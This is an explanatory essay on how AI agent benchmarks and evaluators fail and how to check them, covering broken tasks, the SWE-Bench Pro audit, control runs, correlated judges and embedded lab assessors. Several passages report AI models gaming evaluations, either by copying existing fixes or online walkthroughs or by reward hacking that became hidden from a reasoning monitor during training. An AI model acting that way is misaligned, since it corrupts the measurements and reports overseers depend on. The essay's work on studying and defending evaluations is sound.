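Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks. Because of faults in the harness, 20 of them reject every solution and 10 accept anything, while the other 70 work properly. If the faults have nothing to do with how hard a task is, the scores are:

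| Agent's true score | Passes on the 70 sound tasks | Passes on the 10 that accept anything | Passes on the 20 that reject everything | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| 80% | 56 | 10 | 0 | 66 |
| 60% | 42 | 10 | 0 | 52 |
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent that truly solves 80% loses 14 points and the one that solves 60% loses 8, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 14. If *u* is the share of tasks that reject everything and *v* the share that accept anything, an agent with a true score of *b* gets

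$$s = v + (1 - u - v)\,b$$

A judge with an acceptance rate of 80% and a catch rate of 90% would report the same scores on average.

A plausible score isn't evidence that the harness is sound. Here, an agent that actually solves a third of the tasks would score exactly a third, because the two kinds of fault cancel out.

### Passing by doing nothing

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues looked for such faults in ten popular agent benchmarks. Their post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that seven of the ten contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. The scoring didn't reliably indicate success in seven, and eight had known problems that weren't disclosed.

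An agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline customer-service tasks in the benchmark τ-bench, and it outperformed one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Kang (2025), in a talk also called *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, explains how this can happen. A customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses, so the correct final state of the database is the original one, and an agent that never looked at the ticket passes too.

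Such a task still detects one serious mistake, because an agent that wrongly paid the refund would fail. Subtracting 38 points from the benchmark's scores therefore wouldn't correct them. To tell a competent agent from an idle one, the harness would also have to check that the agent looked up the ticket or gave the customer the right reason.

OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, had the opposite problem. It underestimated agents by 28 percentage points because part of its scoring depended on outdated versions of websites. In one task, the scoring code looked for a page element labeled "search-date". The website no longer used that label, so the code marked correct actions as wrong.

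Some strict tests fail good work over formatting alone. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark in which the correct answer was "$5" and the scoring code rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". In another of its examples, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after the researchers corrected the benchmark.

### Instructions that mislead and tools that aren't there

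Sound scoring code can still give a meaningless result if the task is unclear or impossible. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi et al., 2026) gives an example of each. In one, the agent must "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a second field that isn't in the instructions. In the other, the agent must inspect a project's history with the program git, but git isn't installed and the files contain no history.

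A shortage of memory or disk space can be harder to notice than a missing program, because a solution that runs out of memory on only some attempts looks like the work of an erratic agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which examines a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, treats such limits as defects if they prevent a known correct solution from running reliably.

An environment can also give the agent false information. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a case in MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records. When an agent submits a new entry, the harness checks its format and replies that it has accepted and executed the request, but no code saves the entry. This simplification is deliberate and documented. It doesn't affect an agent that submits the entry and moves on, but an agent that checks its work may find the entry missing and submit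 it again or report a failure. The harness could then give the more careful agent the lower score.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The most thorough public account of a faulty harness concerns SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark developed by Scale AI. Each task comes from a real change that developers made to a software project. The agent gets a description of the change and the code as it was before, then writes its own version. Tests hidden from the agent check whether the new feature works and whether anything else has broken.

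OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 after finding serious flaws in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). It withdrew the recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

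OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the project's code, which helped them judge whether vague instructions were a fault. For instance, a description that doesn't name a file format is acceptable if every neighbouring file uses the same one. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final judgement. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

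In the other, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinions from the instructions, the tests and a reference solution before looking at the automated analysis, and they referred disagreements for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The defects fell mainly into four groups:

| Defect | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
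| Overly strict tests | The tests demand a detail of the code that the instructions never mention | Too low |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests enforce a requirement that the agent couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the feature, so incomplete work passes | Too high |

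OpenAI attributes many of these defects to the tasks' origin. Developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the agent never sees. They had no reason to allow for other correct ways of making that change.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low-coverage tests. The engineers named these as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. The engineers also tended to find more than one defect in a task. "Not broken" was never their most common label for a flagged task.

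Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share may well be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter passed. If 5% of those were broken, that would add about 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since a task can need a repair without being unusable.

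If correct work always failed on 30% of the tasks, no agent could honestly score above 70%. The pass rate was 80.3%, so some of the broken tasks must be passable. Tests with low coverage let incomplete work through, and an agent may guess a requirement that the instructions left out. It may also have found the answer somewhere instead of working it out.

### Answers within reach

The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from real projects, so the agent can sometimes read the original solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

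Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports a measurement by researchers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In 63% of the tasks it passed, the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web, and the harness could not distinguish these fixes from ones the model had worked out itself. When the researchers blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had made up about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points, so it could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without help.

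This kind of fault can affect the ranking of agents as well as their scores. Suppose one agent solves 80% of the tasks without looking up any answers, while another solves 60% and copies the answers to half of the rest. Both score 80%, even if every test is sound.

CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards institute NIST, searched its own evaluation logs for such cases in 2025. In a set of 40 security exercises, agents had to break into a practice system and find a secret string. GPT-5 found the answer in an online walkthrough three times, and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had internet access to install the software they needed. In two tasks, o3 used that access to read a later version of the code that already contained the fix. CAISI also discovered that it had left the answer to one exercise in a configuration file, where agents had found it.

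People confirmed each of the successful cases that CAISI reported, though its log-reading tool may have missed others. CAISI's numbers are far below Cursor's 63%, but it tested older models on different tasks. Its example also shows why cutting off internet access isn't always a complete solution. This can keep an agent from finding leaked answers, but if it also keeps the agent from installing software the task requires, the harness has to supply that software some other way.

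Agents also sometimes pass a task without doing it by gaming the scoring code. But Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat.

### Control runs

A user can find many of these faults before testing a real agent. The first run uses an agent that does nothing. It should score zero, so each pass comes either from a fault or, as in the airline example, from a task where doing nothing gives the right result. In the invented evaluation, this agent scores 10.

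Next the user submits a known correct solution to every task. *Veritas* (2026), which audits benchmarks' scoring code, requires the reference solution to get full marks before any further comparison. *Benchmarks as Software* adds that the solution should run reliably within the agent's time and memory limits, so one successful run may not be enough. In the invented evaluation, the correct solutions score 80.

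These two results are also enough to recover the true scores in that example:

$$b = \frac{66 - 10}{80 - 10} = 0.80 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = \frac{52 - 10}{80 - 10} = 0.60$$

Repairing the tasks is still better, because real faults are rarely this simple. The reference solution usually passes an overly strict test, because developers wrote the test for that solution. A user who ran only the reference solutions to SWE-Bench Pro could get full marks and miss the overly strict tests, which are one of its main defects. The remedy is a second correct solution, written by someone who has read the instructions but not the tests or the reference.

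The third run uses a solution known to be wrong. The solution should look like a serious attempt, because a test may reject an empty answer and still accept a plausible wrong one. The hall committee could use the application that stores bookings in each visitor's own browser, which passed all twenty checks in its original test suite. *Veritas* reports that 6 of 66 official test suites in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted a deliberately corrupted output. In the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the scoring code accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one in 27 of 82 tasks. Across the audit, tests were too lenient more often than too strict.

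Once real agents have run, the user should read some of the logs, starting with the failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts 150 failed runs into agent failures, scoring errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* first had agents inspect the tasks' files. It then ran four combinations of model and coding tool on every task and had a judge attribute each failure to the model or the task. The second step flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed.

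Runs that passed need reading too, because some contain copied answers or incomplete work, though people have less reason to question them. If 5% of an agent's passes are undeserved, a random sample of 59 passes has a 95% chance of including at least one undeserved pass. Agents can do some of this reading. In *TestJack* (2026), one agent examines a run that passed and writes new tests to demonstrate any fault it finds, and a second agent decides which of those tests are fair.

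The user has to repeat the control runs after every change to the harness, such as the new evaluation software that shifted METR's scores for two models. Some changes happen without the user doing anything, as when a website drops a label or an online service that a task depends on starts to behave differently. The user also has to repeat the runs for each new agent. Among the models CAISI examined, only o3 and GPT-5 had solved security exercises by finding the answers online, so a harness that worked for the older models was no longer safe for those two.

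### A penalty on the wrong text

A harness fault during training can make a measure improve while the behaviour it tracks gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google had meant to penalise reward hacking but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results in which terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the model by searching for hacking-related terms would have wrongly concluded that the training was working.

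If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that relied on the model's reasoning would therefore have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start.

In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the misapplied penalty caused the drop in mentions, but the increase in hacking might have happened without the penalty.

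Google could detect the problem because it measured the solutions separately from the reasoning. The hall committee could make the same mistake by turning down every agent whose summary admits a fault. After a few rounds the summaries would be excellent, but the committee would still have to open two browsers to find out whether the applications had improved. Logs are also less informative if training has penalised what agents write in them.

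### Agents as auditors

Few people have time to examine thousands of tasks by hand, so AI agents now do much of this work. Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, gives an agent each task's instructions, environment and scoring code, and asks it to report defects with evidence. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the tool examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found a major defect in 25.7% of them. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where scoring often depends on judges and long lists of criteria.

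People then reviewed 56 of the major findings, taken from 12 leading benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73%, and 91% were at least partly right. If the 73% rate held across all the benchmarks, about 19% of the tasks would have a major defect that the tool had described correctly. Stanford HAI reports a similar result for a method that finds questions that unusually many models get wrong, then has a language model examine them. Of the questions it flagged for human review, 84% had real flaws.

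Agents also miss defects. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 repaired their benchmark, Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate problems in the tasks they compared. The tool had independently found 14 of these, or 17 including partial matches. It had access to logs of agents' attempts as well as the files. When it read only the files, it reported as major, on average, just 53% of the major defects it had found with the logs.

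The human review is a good reason not to delete every task an agent flags. Wang and colleagues found that removing flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%, but removing any group of hard tasks would also raise the average. An expert should decide whether to repair, remove, or keep each flagged task.

That review can't reveal what the agent overlooked. The engineers in OpenAI's audit had the same limitation, since they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. A user can also have the expert examine a random sample of unflagged tasks, mixed in with the flagged ones so that the expert doesn't know which are which.

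## Where the chain of checking can stop

An expert who reviews a benchmark's tasks can also be wrong, so the expert's review needs checking too. A chain of checks must go on forever, return to an earlier check, or stop at something people accept without further checking. Philosophers call this Agrippa's trilemma.

An endless chain is less absurd than it sounds if trust is a matter of probability. Suppose an evaluator is sound with probability 0.95 if the evaluator that checks it is sound, and with probability 0.5 otherwise. If the checker is sound with probability *p*, the evaluator is sound with probability

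$$0.95\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.45\,p$$

Each link passes on only 45% of the effect of the link above it. With five links, the evaluator at the bottom is sound with probability 91.1% if the one at the top is sound, and 89.2% if it is unsound. David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg explore this effect in their 2017 book *Fading Foundations*. A user therefore gains little from a long chain, but still needs measurements of how likely an evaluator is to be sound when the one above it is sound (0.95 here) and when it is unsound (0.5).

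Long chains of checking can fail when the checkers are self-interested. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, models a series of monitors, each of whom can investigate the previous one's accusation at some cost. The fine for inventing an accusation must be larger than the reward for making one, because the next monitor won't always catch the lie. The next monitor's reward for exposing the lie must then be at least as large as that fine, or both monitors could gain by agreeing to hide it. The rewards therefore have to grow along the chain until the budget runs out. At that point monitors stop investigating honestly, which removes the previous monitor's reason to be honest, and so on back to the first. Strulovici concludes that such institutions need some people who behave ethically without being paid for it. The proof assumes that monitors care only about money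 and can bribe each other, so it doesn't carry over directly to language models.

In 2007, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a circle in which B monitors A, C monitors B, and A monitors C. Strulovici objects that this gives each monitor some influence over its own monitor, which invites collusion.

Evaluation with AI judges can become circular without anyone planning it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how this happens with search systems. Researchers confirm that a judge agrees with people, and developers then build the judge's ratings into their systems because doing so improves them. Over time, the ranking of systems comes to measure mostly how closely each one follows the judge. In an extreme case, if someone defined the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, BM25 would get a perfect score.

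### Is the detector good, or is the signal real?

Physicists faced a similar circular problem around 1970. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland reported that his large aluminium bars had picked up gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Other groups built their own bars and found nothing.

In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, the sociologist Harry Collins called the physicists' problem the *experimenters' regress*. To find out whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, they needed a good detector, meaning one that gives the right result. But they couldn't know the right result until they knew whether the waves were there. Weber and the other groups could therefore blame each other's detectors. Collins argued that the experiments alone couldn't end such a dispute, and that physicists ended it partly by judging who was competent and credible.

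The same problem arises when a judge passes 95% of an agent's work. The work may be excellent or the judge may be lenient, and more verdicts from that judge won't reveal which.

The philosopher of science Allan Franklin replied in a 1994 paper, *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, that physicists can calibrate an instrument on signals they already know. Weber's critics had fed pulses of known energy into their bars and checked whether the equipment registered them, which required no assumption about whether gravitational waves existed. In these tests, the critics' method of analysis was also better than Weber's at finding signals of that kind.

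Calibration was only part of the case against Weber. He objected that real waves might have a different shape from the pulses, but the critics then tried his method on their own data and still found nothing. They also found a mistake in one of his computer programs. And he had reported matching signals from his detector and another laboratory's, but the two records were four hours apart because of a mix-up over time zones.

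Franklin's reply breaks the circle, because calibration can show that a detector responds to a certain kind of pulse, whatever anyone believes about gravitational waves. But it doesn't show that the unknown signal is similar enough to the known one, which was Weber's objection and also Collins's. Physicists could use a theory of gravity to predict what a wave should do to a metal bar, but nobody has a comparable theory of the faults an AI agent will leave. So when a judge catches 90% of known faults, there is less reason to assume that the unknown faults resemble them.

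Physicists later used calibration to test people as well as instruments. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly created an artificial signal in the gravitational-wave detectors. Their colleagues analysed it for six months and drafted a paper announcing a discovery. The organisers then revealed in March 2011 that the signal was a test.

### Four places to stop

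The chain of checking can stop most securely at a small mechanical checker, such as the kernel that checks formal proofs. People still have to accept that the checker is sound and that the formal statement means what they intended.

A sample labelled by people works for a much wider range of tasks. The user has to assume that the labels are right and that new work resembles the sample, and the second assumption becomes less safe over time. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that developers can copy any automatic safeguard into the systems under test, for instance by training against a panel of judges or many versions of the prompt. The paper therefore recommends collecting new human judgements of the current systems in every round, because developers can't build judgements into a system before people have made them.

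This is good advice, but a developer can still train a system on last year's human labels, and new labels from similar people would miss the same faults that the old ones missed.

The chain of checking can also stop at outcomes in the world. The choir and the chess club could tell that the hall was double-booked without an evaluator. Suppose the committee installs a new application and 300 evenings pass without a clash. If clashes happened on 1% of evenings, the chance of a run that long would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%.

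The committee has to assume that future evenings will resemble past ones, and that someone will notice a fault and recognise it as one. People notice double bookings, but an application could expose members' phone numbers for years without anyone realising. For some faults, the outcome also comes too late to be useful as a check.

Planted faults don't require anyone to wait or to judge a difficult case, but the committee still has to assume that they are about as hard to find as natural ones, which is the assumption behind Franklin's pulses.

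The committee can partly test this assumption afterwards. Suppose the judge caught 90% of the planted faults. It also rejected 30 applications with confirmed natural faults, but passed 20 others in which users later reported faults. It therefore caught at most 60% of the applications with natural faults (30 of 50), since it may have passed others whose faults nobody has reported. This is well below 90%, so the planted faults were too easy.

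### Taking money from the till

Planted faults can also give a monitor a reason to check carefully. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a contract that makes a monitor responsible for monitoring even if nobody else can see what the monitor saw. Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night.

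Only Bob knows whether he has counted the money. If Ann pays him a bonus for every mismatch, he can invent mismatches, and if she pays it for nights without one, he can report no mismatch without opening the till. If she pays him a fixed wage, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

To solve this, Ann sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he can be sure of his wage only if he counts.

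The payments follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a share *μ* of the work is untouched and the rest contains a planted fault, and let the monitor's cost of checking one piece be 1. Rahman sets the payment at 1/*μ* for correctly passing a piece and 1/(1 − *μ*) for correctly rejecting one. With a fault in 5% of the work, these payments are about 1.05 and 20:

| What the monitor does | Average payment | Cost of checking | Net gain |
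|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports truthfully | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes everything unchecked | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejects everything unchecked | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At these rates, the monitor gains nothing by skipping the check. If Ann raises both payments by 10%, checking earns 1.2 and either kind of guessing earns 1.1. The payment for finding a planted fault must be larger when faults are rarer. With a fault in 1% of the work, that payment would be 100 times the cost of a check.

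Rahman also explains how this ends the regress, so that Ann doesn't need a second monitor to watch Bob. Suppose Bob finds a shortcut, such as weighing the coins instead of counting them. If Ann could set up a situation in which weighing and counting give different patterns of reports, she can use it to make weighing unprofitable. Otherwise, weighing detects theft as well as counting does, and she has no reason to object. Bob may find a further shortcut within that one, but if he has only a finite number of options, the series of shortcuts has to end.

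Airports check their inspectors by superimposing images of bombs on their X-ray screens. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people to do small tasks online, checks its workers by mixing in images whose quality is already known. This method works just as well when the worker is a language model.

Some details of this scheme have to change when it is used to evaluate AI agents. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his pay under her contract if he reports it. Rahman's model avoids this problem because the contract also gives the worker a reason to follow instructions. AI agents leave many real faults in their work, so a user should investigate a report of a fault the user didn't plant before counting it as a false alarm.

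A judge also doesn't earn a wage, so the closest equivalent is to reward it during training for correct verdicts on planted faults. But this may teach it to recognise signs that a fault was planted, such as one odd line in otherwise tidy code, so the user has to test it afterwards on faults made in a different way.

The scheme also depends on secrecy. Rahman acknowledges that the worker and the monitor could both avoid work if the worker told the monitor what to report, and Strulovici adds that the person in charge could collude with the worker. With AI, a leak could be accidental, because a model that both writes the faults and judges the work may find its own faults unusually easy to spot.

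### Two evaluators that miss the same faults

A second evaluator is the most common response to doubts about the first. How much it helps depends on whether it misses different faults. If two evaluators miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%. The second evaluator then catches about a third of the faults the first one misses, instead of four fifths. A weaker second evaluator that misses 40% of faults would help more if its misses were independent of the first one's, since only 8% of faults would get past both.

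Adding more evaluators of the same kind hardly helps. The table assumes that all the evaluators succeed or fail together on a share *ρ* of the faults and independently on the rest, which is the simplest pattern that produces a given correlation.

| Number of evaluators | Missed by all, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.35 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 9.6% | 13.6% |
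| 3 | 0.8% | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| 10 | almost none | 7.0% | 12.0% |

Measurements suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared how often pairs of models agreed with how often they would have agreed if their errors were unrelated. Models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

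*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, also 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

Part of this similarity may come from faulty answer keys. Two perfect models would both be marked wrong on exactly the questions whose official answer is wrong, so their recorded errors would have a correlation of 1. Faulty keys matter most for the best models, which make few real errors.

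The 60% figure is also not the *ρ* in the formula, since it measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The earlier finding that nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes gives a closer estimate of *ρ*. If all votes are equally correlated, *n* judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so that finding implies a correlation between 0.33 and 0.39.

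By planting faults, a user can estimate how strongly two evaluators' misses are correlated. If each evaluator misses 20 faults out of 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss about 4 of the same faults. If they both miss the same 14, the correlation is about 0.6, and the user should look for a different kind of second evaluator, such as a test program or a person with two browsers.

### Judges of judges

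The second evaluator can also judge the first one's verdict instead of the work. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys this method. A *meta-judge* reads the original task, the answer, and a judge's score and reasons. It may choose the best of several judgements, combine them, or discard any it rates below a threshold.

In one study, several models scored each judgement and kept only the high-scoring ones. Precision, the share of kept judgements that were correct, rose by more than 15% on JudgeBench. That test has objectively correct answers, so the chain of checks stops at those answers. But this kind of filter leaves the discarded cases without a verdict. If a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, and a meta-judge keeps 500 judgements of which 460 are right, precision rises from 80% to 92%, but somebody still has to decide the other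 500 cases.

Another study used a single model as the writer, the judge and the meta-judge, and trained it on its own preferences. The model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 20.6% to 29.1% on Arena-Hard. Both tests use another language model as the judge, so the improvement may partly reflect preferences the two models share.

A meta-judge can also have the weaknesses it is meant to correct. The researchers who trained that model had to swap the order of the judgements because position affected its choice, and had to correct for its preference for longer judgements. A third study in the survey found that meta-judges were about as biased as single judges, though they showed modestly less position bias. Silva and colleagues consider the method promising but list shared biases among its unsolved problems.

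In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on Anthropic's own models to rate how much credit Claude deserved.

If the same method produced both figures, the February figure limits how much of the result favouritism could explain. People led nearly all the work in February, so if the raters had wrongly credited Claude with 5% of the work that people led, the estimate for that month would have been about 5%. It was below 1%, so a constant bias of this kind can't account for the rise.

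A growing bias could account for some of it. If people and Claude shared more tasks in August, a rater had more doubtful cases in which to lean towards Claude. Anthropic could check this by asking the staff involved to label a random sample. A sample of 200 tasks would give a margin of error of about 6 points. The chain would then stop at people's accounts of their own work, which may also be biased, though probably in a different way.

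### Who pays the auditor?

Evaluating organisations have the same problems as judges, and someone also has to hire them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed new certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Even so, the going price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

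The two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. In each region, the researchers randomly assigned half of the plants to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned each plant its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
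- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings agreed with the agency's.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

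Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports under one system with the same auditor's reports under the other, and the result held. The change in conditions therefore made the reports more accurate, without better people or better instruments. In terms of the catch rate, the auditors already had the ability, and the new system gave them a reason to look and to report what they found.

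The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the plants got all of them together, but evidence from the second year suggests the accuracy payments had some effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues compare the repeated readings with Rahman's contract. Pollution already varies, so the agency could test auditors on it without secretly releasing any more. The chain of checking stopped at the agency, and the researchers had to assume it was honest.

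### Assessors inside the AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's, to narrow the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

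METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how these terms work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

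Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list, in general terms, what it could and couldn't discuss. It notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't check METR's interpretation and have to decide how far to trust METR.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Publishing an unwelcome finding is some evidence of independence, although the evaluator's strongest objections may rest on evidence it couldn't publish.

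METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, but it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also had access to and free use of other AI companies' models, which it uses in its own research. This is a weaker tie than a fee, but losing access could still hurt an organisation that studies these models.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to Gujarat's old system, since Anthropic pays the firm that evaluates it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

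OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower:

| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed |
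| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff have six weeks on site to review OpenAI's evaluations, so Transluce is checking an evaluator.

Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a safety monitor had been off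 for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as a log, to publish this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe its own limits as essential. Such a description lets readers tell whether Apollo found nothing or couldn't look, though they still can't learn what it would have found.

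The scope has already caused a dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In December, Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outside researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

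The most important feature of Gujarat's reformed system that METR's assessment lacks is random repeat measurement. Readers can't repeat METR's analysis because the report leaves out most of the evidence. A second organisation with the same access could re-examine a random share of the questions, say a fifth, without knowing METR's answers. This would cost less than a second full assessment and give both teams more reason to be careful.

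### Conditions for delegation

Some people think the search for verified evaluators is a mistake. People rely on experts every day without checking them, and scientists use results they have no time to reproduce. They can do this because their colleagues have to answer for mistakes. On this view, people should ask under what conditions they can safely delegate evaluation to an AI system, instead of trying to prove that the system is trustworthy.

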